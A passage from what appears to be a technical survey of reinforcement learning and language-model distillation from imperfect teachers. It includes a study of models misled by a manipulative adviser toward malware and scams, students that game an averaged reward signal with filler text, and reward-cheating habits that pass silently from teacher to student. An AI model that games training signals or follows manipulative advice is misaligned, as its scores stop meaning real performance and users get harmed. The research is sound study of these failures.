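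To apply the condition, the student has to know the advised action, what reward the teacher went on to collect, and how likely the teacher was to choose that action. The condition's logic also has a gap, because the teacher earned its return of 8 by continuing to follow its own policy. A student that makes the same first move but can't follow it up may earn only 3, less than the 5 it expected without the advice. Pac-Man teachers that sent beginners towards distant power pellets raised the same concern.

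*When to Follow the Teacher* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap for language models. Its method evaluates the teacher's action by the reward the student would get if it took that action and then finished by itself. In the example, that reward is 3, so training would make the action less likely, although the teacher's own return was 8.

They also measured how often a stronger teacher's choice helps. In 512 answers to reasoning problems, they replaced one word or word fragment with the teacher's top choice and let the student finish the answer. At the points where the two models disagreed most, the change turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%.

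Their training method, which needs no such replacements, reinforces the student's choices when its answer is correct, especially those that the teacher also rates highly. When the answer is wrong, it moves the student towards the alternatives that the teacher prefers. A small student model trained this way solved 35.0% of one set of competition mathematics problems, compared with about 32% after copying the teacher everywhere and 22.3% after reinforcement learning alone. But in a related experiment, in which the teacher was a copy of the student that could see the solution, one model's score on 50 biology questions fell from 36% to 32%.

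### Estimating how reliable each adviser is

A student with several advisers can learn which ones to trust. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021), the student estimates each trainer's consistency *C*, the probability that its feedback is correct. The trainers say "right" or "wrong" about the action the student has taken, rather than naming an action to take.

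For each action in each state, the student counts how often a trainer has said "right" (*h*⁺) and "wrong" (*h*⁻). It also has a current probability *P* that the action is the best one, based on its own rewards and on the feedback so far. The estimate is

$$C_{s,a} = \frac{P\,h^+ + (1-P)\,h^-}{h^+ + h^-}$$

Suppose a trainer has said "right" eight times and "wrong" twice about an action, and the student is 90% sure that the action is best. The student estimates the trainer's reliability as 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. It uses this value to update *P*, the probability that the action is best, and repeats the calculation, which moves the estimate towards 0.8. It then averages the estimates over the states and actions it meets to get one figure per trainer.

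The student weighs the trainer's feedback by *C*, the probability that the feedback is correct. If *C* is 0.8, each "right" multiplies the odds of the action against any alternative by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If *C* is 0.5, the odds stay the same. If *C* is 0.2, the odds fall to a quarter, so praise from a trainer that is usually wrong counts against the action.

Yamagata and colleagues tested a student that estimates each trainer's consistency, meaning how often the trainer's feedback is right. The student learned a 5-by-5 version of Pac-Man from eight simulated trainers with consistencies from 0.2 to 0.9, each giving feedback 20% of the time. Its estimates all converged towards the true values, and it did clearly better than a student that learned alone and one that assumed a consistency of 0.8 for every trainer. In tests with one trainer at a time, a trainer that was right 20% of the time helped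 about as much as one that was right 80% of the time.

An adversary is this useful only because there are two possible answers. If a trainer that is always wrong says "wrong", the student knows the action is right. But if an adviser that is always wrong names one of four moves, the student can rule out only that move and must still choose among the other three.

The method needs repeated feedback on the same states, so it works only if the task has a limited number of states and actions. It also keeps only a single average per teacher, so a teacher that is always wrong in the same few states can still get a high score, and the student would trust it there too. An adversary could exploit this by giving good advice until a critical moment. Yamagata and colleagues suggest separate estimates for groups of states but did not test this.

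Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Learning*, judge advisers by what happens after the student follows them. Several beginners train on separate copies of a task and suggest actions to each other. After following a tip, the student calculates

$$\omega = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')) - Q(s, \pi(s))$$

To judge a tip, the student adds the reward to the discounted value of the new state, then subtracts the value of what it would have done alone. It uses the result to update its trust in the peer that gave the tip. The student then picks among the suggestions at random, with better odds for peers it trusts more. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, by contrast, the student always chose the teacher with the highest past reward, so one teacher's early lead could become permanent.

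Derstroff and colleagues tested a group in which an adversary kept directing the other agents away from the goal of a grid task. Following its advice brought no immediate penalty, because the only reward came at the goal. The group still learned faster than an agent training alone. In another test, they grouped two learners with a fixed expert and a fixed novice. The learners soon preferred the expert's advice, then stopped relying on it once they outperformed the expert.

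Trust mattered much less when all the peers were honest. In a 27-by-27 grid, students averaged a score of 58 with the trust mechanism, 69 when they picked among the suggestions at random, and 32 when they learned alone. Most of the benefit seems to have come from trying other agents' ideas rather than from knowing whose were best.

### Poor estimates when advice matters most

TADPO's condition and both ways of judging advisers depend on the student's own estimates of what is good, which are least accurate when the student is a beginner. If the student would earn 5 from a state but expects 10, it ignores a teacher whose return is 8, even though that teacher does better. If it would earn 10 but expects 5, it copies the same teacher and learns from worse behavior than its own.

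Estimates of reliability have the same problem. In the example above, the trainer said "right" eight times and "wrong" twice. If the student is only 10% sure that the action is best, the formula gives a reliability of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 instead of 0.74, so the same feedback makes the trainer look like an adversary. Repeating the calculation moves the estimate towards 0.2. Derstroff and colleagues likewise warn that a student that judges advice by its own Q-values may reject an expert early on.

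An older test, the Q-filter, is especially vulnerable to errors in the student's Q-values. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017), the student stops copying a demonstrated action once its Q-values favour a different one. This sped up learning overall but gave mixed results on longer tasks. *Bayesian Q-learning With Imperfect Expert Demonstrations* (2022) argues that learned Q-values are often too unreliable and unstable to judge an expert by.

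*Improving Learning from Demonstrations by Learning from Experience* (2021) compares such a filter with a copying weight that shrinks over time. The table shows the final rewards for three simulated robots.

| Robot | Shrinking weight | Q-filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,704 | 1,810 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,602 | 1,631 |
| Walker | 4,065 | 3,156 |

The paper attributes the difference partly to the student's poor early estimates and partly to the filter's abrupt switching. Its text gives a loss of about 20% for Ant and Walker, which fits the figures for Walker but not for Ant, where the loss is 62%. The schedule still did better in all three tasks, although it doesn't check the advice.

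TADPO is less exposed to errors in the student's estimates than the Q-filter, because it compares the teacher's measured return with a student estimate, while the Q-filter relies on the student's estimates for both actions. The direction of the error also matters. A student whose estimates start too low accepts nearly all advice at first and becomes more selective as its estimates rise, which is a good default only if the teacher is competent.

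Another option is to give the student reasonable estimates before it starts, as Kadkol and Wong did with their head start. They did not use these estimates to judge advice, and a harmful teacher would distort them.

If a program can check the student's final answers, the student needs no estimate of its own. Sabbaghi and colleagues' method compares several attempts at the same problem. If they all fail, they score the same and the student learns nothing from the teacher, so the weakest students get the least help. *DiffGate* (2026) uses the teacher's guidance only on failed attempts, so a beginner gets plenty of it, but it doesn't test whether that guidance would have led this student to a correct answer.

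### What a distrustful student loses

Any test that blocks bad advice will also block some good advice. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in six language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models had already finished training, so the experiment concerns decisions, not learning. The models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best offer from listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, which had access to the right answer, gave either helpful or deliberately harmful advice.

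The models could often recognize harmful advice. When asked to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, they gave harmful advice an average of −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. When they weren't asked for a rating, they often followed the harmful advice. Models that did better alone were not significantly better at resisting it.

Robinson and colleagues tried two defences. The first warned the model that the advice might be manipulative. In the second, the model chose an action without seeing the advice, and separately rated the advised action without seeing the adviser's arguments. The ratings raised or lowered a trust score, which started at 0.5. The model followed the advice over its own choice only if the trust score was higher than its usual success rate on the task.

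The table shows average success rates. The last two rows combine the rates without a defence with the average change from each defence. Without an adviser, the models succeeded 71% of the time.

| Defence | Harmful adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 75% |
| Separate rating and trust score | 67% | 74% |

The stronger defence removed most of the harm but also most of the benefit. A helpful adviser raised the success rate by only about 3 points with the defence, compared with 20 without it. The formula for the trust score explains much of this. After one rating *v* above zero, trust rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + *v*²/4. An average rating for helpful advice, 0.54, raises trust only to 0.57, below the models' usual success rate of 0.71. The advised action would need a rating above about 0.92 for the model to follow the advice the first time. Two of the three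 tasks consist of a single decision, so the adviser can't build trust over repeated advice.

The best policy depends on how common harmful advisers are. On these averages, following advice without a defence is best if fewer than about 32% of advisers are harmful, and ignoring all advice is best above about 39%. The stronger defence is best only between those two figures. These thresholds come from just 24 tasks and treat every failure as equally bad. More caution is worthwhile if a failure means installing a virus.

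The defence also depends on accurate ratings. In another test with Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the models rated harmful moves less accurately, and the simple warning protected them better than the trust score did.

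## Training the student to copy the teacher's policy

Distillation makes the teacher's behaviour the goal of training, so the student's own reward no longer protects it from bad advice. The teacher gives its probability for every available action, and training adjusts the student until its own probabilities match. The student gets much more information about each state this way than it would from the teacher's top action alone. For example, if the teacher gives two actions probabilities of 50% and 49%, the student learns that the teacher treats them as almost interchangeable.

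### The loss and its minimum

The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In state *s* it is

$$D(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S) = \sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_T(a \mid s)}{\pi_S(a \mid s)}$$

where π*_T* is the teacher's policy and π*_S* the student's. Suppose the teacher goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, while an untrained student picks either with probability 0.5. The loss is

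$$0.8 \log\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \log\frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193$$

The divergence falls to 0.026 when the student goes left with probability 0.7 and to 0 at 0.8, then rises to 0.140 at 0.95. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if the two policies are identical, so it is smallest when the student's policy matches the teacher's.

The student learns to copy the teacher whether or not the teacher is correct. If going right earns 1 point and going left earns nothing, the student's average score falls from 0.5 points before training to 0.2 afterwards. The formula doesn't include reward, so nothing in training counteracts this drop.

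Adding the reward to the objective helps only partly. If training maximizes the expected reward minus λ times the copying loss, the trained student goes right with probability 0.45 when λ is 1 and 0.92 when λ is 0.1. The probability reaches 1 only when λ is 0.

### From DAgger to kickstarting

The simplest way to copy the teacher is to train the student on states from the teacher's own play. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that one mistake can take the student into states missing from the training data, where it makes more mistakes. If the student errs with probability ε in the teacher's states and can lose at most 1 point per step, it can lose up to *T*²ε more points than the teacher over *T* steps. For an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is 10 points.

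Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. The teacher performs the task, and the student trains to copy its actions.
2. The student performs the task, and the teacher labels every state the student reaches with the action it would have taken there.
3. The student trains on all the data collected so far, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.

The student then loses at most about *uT*ε more points than the teacher, where ε is the error rate in the student's own states and *u* is the most points one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. With *u* at 2, the limit in the example falls from 10 points to 0.2. But if the teacher can't recover from the student's mistakes, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the improvement disappears.

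*Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) applied distillation to agents trained by reinforcement learning on Atari games. The teachers output Q-values instead of probabilities, so the researchers made each action's probability proportional to exp(*Q*/τ), where τ is the temperature. Two actions with Q-values of 1.00 and 0.98 get probabilities of 50.5% and 49.5% at a temperature of 1, but 88% and 12% at 0.01, the temperature that worked best.

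In Breakout, students that matched the teacher's action probabilities scored 288, close to the teacher's own score of 304. Students that copied only its top action scored 236, and students that reproduced its Q-values scored 103. Across ten games, networks with about a fifteenth of the teacher's parameters performed as well as the teachers.

Some students outscored their teachers, although the loss gives no reason to expect this. In Q\*bert, the student scored 7,113 and the teacher 4,590. A student never matches its teacher exactly, and retraining may smooth out some of the noise in the teacher's choices, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

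Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put reward back into the objective. Their student plays the tasks itself and trains on a loss like the one Tholl and colleagues later used, with a copying term whose weight λ falls over time. They tested the method on 30 tasks in a simulated 3D world, scoring agents on a scale where 100 is human level. The teacher was a small network that scored 39.7 after 10 billion frames of training, and the students were larger networks.

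| Weight of the copying term | Student's score after 1 billion frames | After 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| From 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Set automatically during training | 39.4 | 56.9 |

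Early in training, all the taught students had a similar lead over the student without a teacher. When the weight on copying the teacher stayed constant, the taught student then stopped improving just above its teacher's score and finished more than 10 points below the student without a teacher. Fading the weight fast enough avoided this.

Specialist teachers for the individual tasks raised the final score to 73.8. One of these specialists had failed to learn its task, a game of laser tag against a single opponent. The weight on this teacher soon dropped to zero, and the student still mastered the game by using what it had learned from the specialist for the three-opponent version.

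Mixing copying with reward can also keep the student from converging. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) proves that a student with a table of action probabilities converges to the teacher's policy if it copies in the states it reaches itself and keeps trying every action. The paper also gives a case in which the student's policy cycles forever once reward is added. In that case, the teacher can distinguish two states that look the same to the student.

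The cycling can happen because the copying update adjusts the student's actions in each state but ignores how those actions affect which states come next. Czarnecki and colleagues correct this by also penalizing the student for moving to states where it disagrees with the teacher. They add that researchers often lower the learning rate or stop training early, which can hide the problem.

### On-policy distillation of language models

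Distillation on the student's own attempts is now a common stage in training language models. The developers of Qwen3, GLM-5 and MiMo all use it. For a language model, the state is the question plus the text written so far, and an action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Training repeats three steps:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates, for each token, how likely it would have been to write that token at that point.
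3. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher's probability for it is higher than the student's, and less likely if it is lower.

The signal for token *yₜ*, with *hₜ* as the text before it, is

$$\Delta_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid h_t)$$

In the two-action example, the signal is +0.47 when the student goes left and −0.92 when it goes right. The student goes each way half the time, so the average is −0.223. This is the negative of the reverse KL, which is the KL divergence with the two policies swapped. The reverse KL is also zero only when the policies match, so the student's target is still the teacher's policy.

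Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* that most developers use this version because it takes the least compute. Others compare the two models' probabilities for the student's most likely tokens, or for the whole vocabulary.

A student that copies a teacher gets a signal for every token, while reinforcement learning on the same task would give it one score for the whole answer. Developers use this copying to pass abilities from large models to small ones and to merge several specialized teachers into one model, as *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) describes.

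The teacher has often itself been trained with reinforcement learning, and this seems to matter more than its size. Yang and colleagues compared two teachers for each of two students. One teacher had extra reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the other was a larger model trained in the same way as the student. The students trained on either 7,000 problems that both teachers had solved or 7,000 that both had failed. The table shows the students' gains, in percentage points, on six mathematics tests.

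| Student | Teacher | Gain from problems both teachers failed | Gain from problems both solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4B model with extra reinforcement learning | +13.7 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8B model, same training as the student | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 1.5B model with extra reinforcement learning | +6.1 | +4.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 7B model, same training as the student | 0.0 | −0.6 |

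Whether the teacher had solved the problems made little difference. The labels marking problems as solved or failed are rough, since one wrong attempt counted as a failure, but this roughness can't explain why a teacher that solved every problem produced no improvement.

Yang and colleagues think the students learn where in an answer to leave more than one continuation likely. At most points the teacher gives nearly all its probability to one continuation, and at a few it spreads the probability over several. To test this, they changed an unsuccessful teacher's uncertainty pattern to match a successful one's, but kept the unsuccessful teacher's ranking of the tokens. The altered teacher improved the student.

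There is also evidence that distillation mostly makes a student more reliable at what it could already do. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeded. Distilled students did clearly better than the original model for *k* up to 64, but the original model caught up as *k* rose towards 1,024.

### Guidance away from the teacher's own path

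The student's attempts also lead the teacher into unfamiliar states. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, studied this effect in a simple navigation task. They used reinforcement learning to train two small networks to cross a plane, each towards its own target, then distilled one into the other. The angle between the targets, which ranged from 30 to 90 degrees, determined how much the two policies differed before distillation.

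The teacher's guidance was reliable near its own path and got noisier with distance, much as the table-cleaning specialist could only guess in states off its usual route. Students still learned at every angle if the signal for each move came from that move alone. Another version, which credited each move with the sum of its own signal and all later ones, worked at 30 and 45 degrees but became unreliable at 60 degrees and above, because the sums for the first moves included noise from the far end of the path. The summed version worked again with a perfect teacher, so the cause was poor guidance, not the distance between the policies.

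Language models show a similar pattern. The further a student gets into its answer, the more the teacher's probabilities differ from its own, and students trained only on late parts of their answers sometimes ended up worse than they started. Zhang, Chai and colleagues therefore tried training only on the opening of each answer, up to a tenth of the maximum length. One student averaged 53.3% on three mathematics tests after 5.3 hours of training on openings, compared with 54.8% after 29.7 hours on full answers. Another scored slightly higher with openings than with full answers, at 74.1% compared with 73.0%.

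Training on only the opening part of a path is not enough for every task. In a harder navigation task with an obstacle, students that trained on the first fifth of the path never reached the target, because they had no guidance for getting around the obstacle. Starting with short attempts and gradually lengthening them worked in both settings.

The same researchers also reversed the roles, using a weaker model to teach a stronger one. The stronger model's accuracy fell towards the weaker one's, as expected, since the loss trains the student to match its teacher.

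Since the student writes its own training data, its errors can compound. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Torr and Ren, 2026) describes updates that bring the student closer to the teacher token by token but also make failed answers more likely. The next round then has more states in which the teacher is unreliable. *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) aims to stop this cycle by steering the student's attempts towards text that the teacher would also be likely to produce.

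### The strongest Qwen3 teacher

Wang and colleagues compared four teachers for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model that had only been pretrained. The teachers were 1.7B and 4B models, each with and without extra reinforcement learning. The 4B model with reinforcement learning was the best at mathematics, averaging 65.4% on seven tests, but students learned least from it. They learned most from the 1.7B model with reinforcement learning, which itself averaged 50.2%.

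Despite this ranking, the two teachers produced similar results. The student's average score rose from 4.5% before training to 26.7% with the strongest model as teacher and 28.1% with the smaller one. When Wang and colleagues capped extreme signals, the averages after training were 28.1% and 28.6%, respectively. They also describe the strongest teacher's student as stuck near 2% on one competition test, but their results table lists scores of 9.4% to 13.5%.

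With a better-trained student of the same size, the 4B teacher did better on three of four tests. The result therefore reflects how well the teacher and student match, and doesn't mean that strong models teach badly in general.

To see why the match was poor, Wang and colleagues averaged the teacher's signal over each of the student's answers and subtracted the average for wrong answers from the average for correct ones. A useful teacher should give a positive difference. For the strongest teacher, the difference stayed negative, so its signal favored the student's wrong answers over the correct ones.

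Averaging the signal over tokens also lets a student improve its score without reasoning any better. Suppose a wrong answer has 100 tokens and a total signal of −60, or −0.6 per token. If the student adds 900 tokens of neutral filler, the average rises to −0.06. Some students wrote until they hit the length limit. Others stopped after a safe opening phrase, before reaching any step that the teacher might score negatively. In both cases the average signal rose while accuracy collapsed. Capping extreme signals reduced the problem.

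### Teachers that follow the student's errors

DAgger's guarantee requires a teacher that can recover from the student's mistakes. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests whether language models can do this, using a 4B teacher and a 1.7B student partway through distillation. The researchers took 150 correct and 150 wrong answers by the student, cut each at eight points from the start to about seven-eighths of the way through, and had the teacher finish the answer 16 times from each cut.

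For 85 of the wrong answers, the teacher could solve the problem from scratch at least half the time. On these, its success rate fell from 0.82 at the start to 0.29 at the last cut. The teacher was adopting the student's mistakes, and the share of its attempts that ended in the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. The length of the text was not the main cause of the drop, because the teacher's success rate on the student's correct answers never fell below 0.93.

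Yet the teacher could still recognize errors. When the researchers asked it to list the mistakes in the unfinished answers, 73% to 81% of those it flagged were real, according to another model that had the correct answer. This share was about the same for answers the teacher almost never continued correctly as for those it nearly always did. The test doesn't measure how many errors the teacher missed.

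About a third of training tokens came at points from which the teacher would succeed less than 20% of the time. Individual signals at these points may still be useful, but a student that copied the teacher perfectly from there would usually fail.

The same researchers used the teacher's criticism to improve its guidance. Given the correct result, the teacher lists the errors in a wrong answer, and the student uses the list to rewrite everything after the last error. The teacher also sees the list when it scores the new text, but the student trains without seeing it. Three-quarters of the way through the rewritten part, the teacher's success rate was 0.67, compared with 0.14 at the same point in the original answers. The student averaged 54.7% on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.1% with ordinary on-policy distillation.

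### Preparing the teacher on the student's attempts

A more direct remedy is to let the teacher practise in the states where it will have to teach. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, do this before distillation begins:

1. The student answers each training problem, and the system cuts one answer per problem at a random point between 1% and 90% of its length.
2. The teacher continues from the cut and earns a reward if the final answer is correct. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the teacher's own continuation, so the teacher doesn't learn to imitate the student's text.
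3. The teacher's weights stay fixed from then on, and ordinary on-policy distillation follows.

A 4B teacher solved 61.0% of test problems from scratch but only 28.9% when it had to continue from halfway through a student's answer. This training made it a better teacher, raising its accuracy from the halfway point to 49.9%, but lowered its accuracy from scratch by 6.6 points.

The table shows the students' average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

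| Teacher | Student | Unprepared teacher | Prepared teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Base | 31.5% | 35.3% |
| R1-Distill-7B | R1-Distill-1.5B | 30.2% | 33.2% |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.0% | 42.8% |

In the first two pairs, the researchers also gave another copy of the teacher the same amount of reinforcement learning, but had it start each problem from the beginning. Its students did worse than the prepared teacher's, so the benefit came from practice in the student's states and not just from more training.

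Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, prepared a 4B teacher in much the same way. Their 1.7B student averaged 47.7% on eight tests, compared with 39.4% for standard on-policy distillation. Most of the difference comes from the teacher also taking over to write parts of the student's answers during training. An existing method that used the same kind of takeovers, but whose teacher had practised on problems from the beginning, reached 45.4%. The remaining 2.3 points are probably due to the teacher's preparation, and this gap stayed about the same over three repeated runs.

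Preparing the teacher takes extra computation, which the comparisons of student training time leave out. This is easier to justify if one teacher serves several students. Ma and colleagues' teacher had practised on the 1.7B model's attempts, and they also used it to train a 0.6B model. That student averaged 30.8%, about one percentage point more than with the best alternative.

### Weighting the teacher's signal by the student's reward

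A prepared teacher may still prefer steps that the student can't follow up. Sabbaghi and colleagues deal with this by weighting each of the teacher's actions by its advantage for the student. Training maximizes

$$J = \sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)\,\log \pi_S(a \mid s), \qquad A(s,a) = Q_S(s,a) - V_S(s)$$

*Q_S*(*s*, *a*) is the student's chance of success if it takes action *a* and then finishes by itself. *V_S*(*s*) is its chance if it chooses every action itself, including the first. Without the factor *A*, this would be ordinary distillation in the student's states.

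Suppose again that the teacher goes left with probability 0.8 and the student with probability 0.5. The student would succeed 20% of the time after going left and 60% after going right. Under its own policy it succeeds 40% of the time, so the advantage is −0.2 for left and +0.2 for right. Multiplying each advantage by the teacher's probability of taking that action gives weights of 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.16 for left and 0.2 × 0.2 = +0.04 for right. Training now makes the student less likely to go left, even though the teacher usually does.

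In the researchers' simplified model of a single update, a step of size 0.5 with ordinary copying lowers the student's chance of success from 40% to 36%, while the same step with the weights raises it to about 42%. The researchers prove that such a weighted step never lowers the expected reward if it is small enough. The proof assumes exact advantages and updates, but real training has to estimate both, so the proof doesn't rule out failures like the drop in one model's biology score.

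They also prove that adding reward to a copying loss does not always work. For any fixed weight on the copying term, there is a two-step task in which the teacher gets more reward than the student, yet a small step on the combined objective lowers the student's reward. Fading out the copying term, as in kickstarting, eventually removes this conflict, but not early in training.

In practice, Sabbaghi and colleagues estimate the advantage from the student's ordinary attempts. They measure each attempt's reward relative to the average of the others, then multiply it, for each token, by the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. They cap this ratio at 4 so that rare tokens don't dominate.

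Chen and Pang (2026), in *Residual Advantage*, give the teacher a smaller role. The final reward sets the average credit for an answer, and the teacher only shifts credit between its tokens:

$$A_t = A^V + \lambda\,\big(A^d_t - \bar A^d\big)$$

*A^V* is the credit from the final reward, and *A^d_t* measures how much more probable token *t* is under the teacher than under the student, relative to the student's alternatives. Subtracting the average of *A^d_t* over the answer makes the teacher's contributions sum to zero, so the average credit for a wrong answer stays negative however high a probability the teacher assigns it.

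The measure uses the difference between the teacher's and student's probabilities, which is bounded, instead of the difference between their logarithms. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.0001, the difference between the logarithms is about −8.5, while the difference between the probabilities is about −0.5. A single token is therefore less likely to dominate an update.

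Adding the teacher in this way improved reinforcement learning in all 24 of Chen and Pang's comparisons. With one common algorithm, a 1.7B student averaged 27.5% on three mathematics tests without the teacher and 29.9% with it. On-policy distillation alone also gave 27.5%. Letting the teacher keep learning from the rewards for the student's attempts raised the average to 31.1%, but the share of problems that the student solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 44.8% to 44.3%.

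## Which of a teacher's faults survive in a student that copies it

A student that copies its teacher can also copy the teacher's lack of skill, its consistent mistakes, and its unwanted habits, such as cheating to earn reward. Lack of skill is the easiest for the student to overcome. Unwanted habits are the hardest to notice, because they can pass to the student through training data that shows no sign of them.

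### Lack of skill

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones, and the students could outperform their teachers. The idea is that a strong model already has much of the ability it needs, and the labels draw that ability out. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), Park, Bae and colleagues note that later refinements often recovered only part of the gap between weak and strong supervision. Training pulls the student towards the weak teacher's level as long as the student's target is the teacher's policy.

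Two methods from 2026 avoid this by using the direction in which a weak teacher improved instead of its final policy. The first comes from Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*. It compares a small model before and after reinforcement learning and adds the difference to the student's own starting model:

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(\cdot \mid s) = \text{softmax}\big(z_{\text{base}}(s) + \alpha\,(z^{+}(s) - z^{-}(s))\big)$$

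Here *z* is a model's scores for the possible next tokens, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. *z*⁺ comes from the improved small model, *z*⁻ from the same model before it improved, and *z*_base from the student's starting model. The factor α sets how much of the difference to add. The student then trains on its own answers to match this target.

Suppose the correct action is to go right, and the student does so with probability 0.5. Training raised the small model's probability of going right from 0.1 to 0.3. Copying the small model would lower the student's probability to 0.3. But training also raised the small model's odds from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of 3.86. Multiplying the student's even odds by that factor gives a target probability of 0.79.

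Yu and colleagues used a model with 4 billion parameters to teach one with 8 billion. After reinforcement learning, the small model averaged 48.8% on four mathematics tests. The student started at 17.0% and reached 46.5% with ordinary on-policy distillation and 51.8% with the new method. In programming, the student also did better with the new method than with ordinary distillation, but its score of 60.9% was just below its teacher's 61.5%.

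The second method, by Park and colleagues, has no target policy at all. The student learns from a program that checks its answers, and the teacher only changes the size of some of the student's updates:

$$\tilde g = g + \lambda\,(d \cdot g)\,d$$

The vector *g* is the change that the reward alone would produce in the student's scores. The unit vector *d* is the direction in which the teacher's scores moved during its own training. If *g* is (3, 4), *d* is (1, 0) and λ is 0.5, the update becomes (4.5, 4). If *g* is (−3, 4), the update becomes (−4.5, 4), so the method also speeds up moves away from the teacher when the reward favors them. The teacher has no effect if *g* is zero.

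The table shows average scores over five points during training, so it favours methods that learn quickly.

| | Mathematics | Reasoning puzzles | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 38.7 | 44.7 | 38.2 |
| Student before training | 26.0 | 5.0 | 27.7 |
| Reward only | 39.4 | 41.8 | 35.8 |
| Copying only | 39.4 | 42.8 | 38.5 |
| Copying and reward | 44.0 | 44.4 | 36.3 |
| Park and colleagues' method | 51.9 | 55.2 | 40.1 |

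Park and colleagues' method averaged 60.8 on the three tasks they used to compare it with Yu and colleagues' method, which averaged 49.2. The comparison is uneven because only Park and colleagues' student also learned from reward. A student that learned from reward alone scored 45.4.

"Weak" in these experiments mostly means small. The teachers had already trained on the task and scored well above their untrained students, so the results show that a small teacher need not limit a larger student. Yu and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which they took the difference between two untrained models that scored 14.9% and 1.7% in mathematics, both below the student's 17.0%. The student still improved to 23.0%.

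A student can do well even when its teacher performs poorly. Park and colleagues stopped one teacher's training early, when it solved only 29% of a set of logic puzzles, and its student went on to solve about 88%.

### Mistakes that the teacher repeats

Taking the difference between two versions of a teacher cancels the mistakes that both make equally. In ordinary distillation, the student copies those mistakes. A simple precaution is to leave out every problem the teacher can't solve, but this also discards useful guidance. As described earlier, students can gain as much from problems the teacher failed as from problems the teacher solved.

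Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, keep the failed problems but give them different weights. They work with a fixed set of student answers and teacher probabilities, which training reuses many times, so bad guidance keeps coming back. The method has four steps:

1. The teacher attempts every problem once, which splits the problems into solved and failed ones.
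2. A copy of the student trains only on its answers to the solved problems, with the teacher's guidance.
3. For each answer to a failed problem, the system measures how much this training raised or lowered the probability of the student's tokens. If a token's probability rose from 0.2 to 0.3, for example, the signal is log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41.
4. The final student trains on all the answers. On failed problems, an answer counts for more if its signal is high and steady.

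The signal shows whether an answer resembles what the student learns from successful teaching, not whether the answer or the teacher's guidance is correct. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, the weights raised accuracy on one competition test from 66.4% to 69.1%, the largest gain across five tests. The other gains were between 1.6 and 2.0 points.

Another method, from *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026), adds up the teacher's signal over each of the student's answers and drops the answer from training if the total disagrees with the reward, as when the teacher favours a wrong answer. In Ai and colleagues' comparison, this filter did worse than unfiltered distillation in five of six mathematics results, so dropping answers seems to do some harm itself.

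A teacher can also mislead a student that is already right. *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies models that transcribe page images, and looks for places where the student's next token is correct but the teacher prefers a wrong one. The teacher's guidance became less favourable as the student's reward rose. The paper proposes reducing the guidance on pages where the student already scores well.

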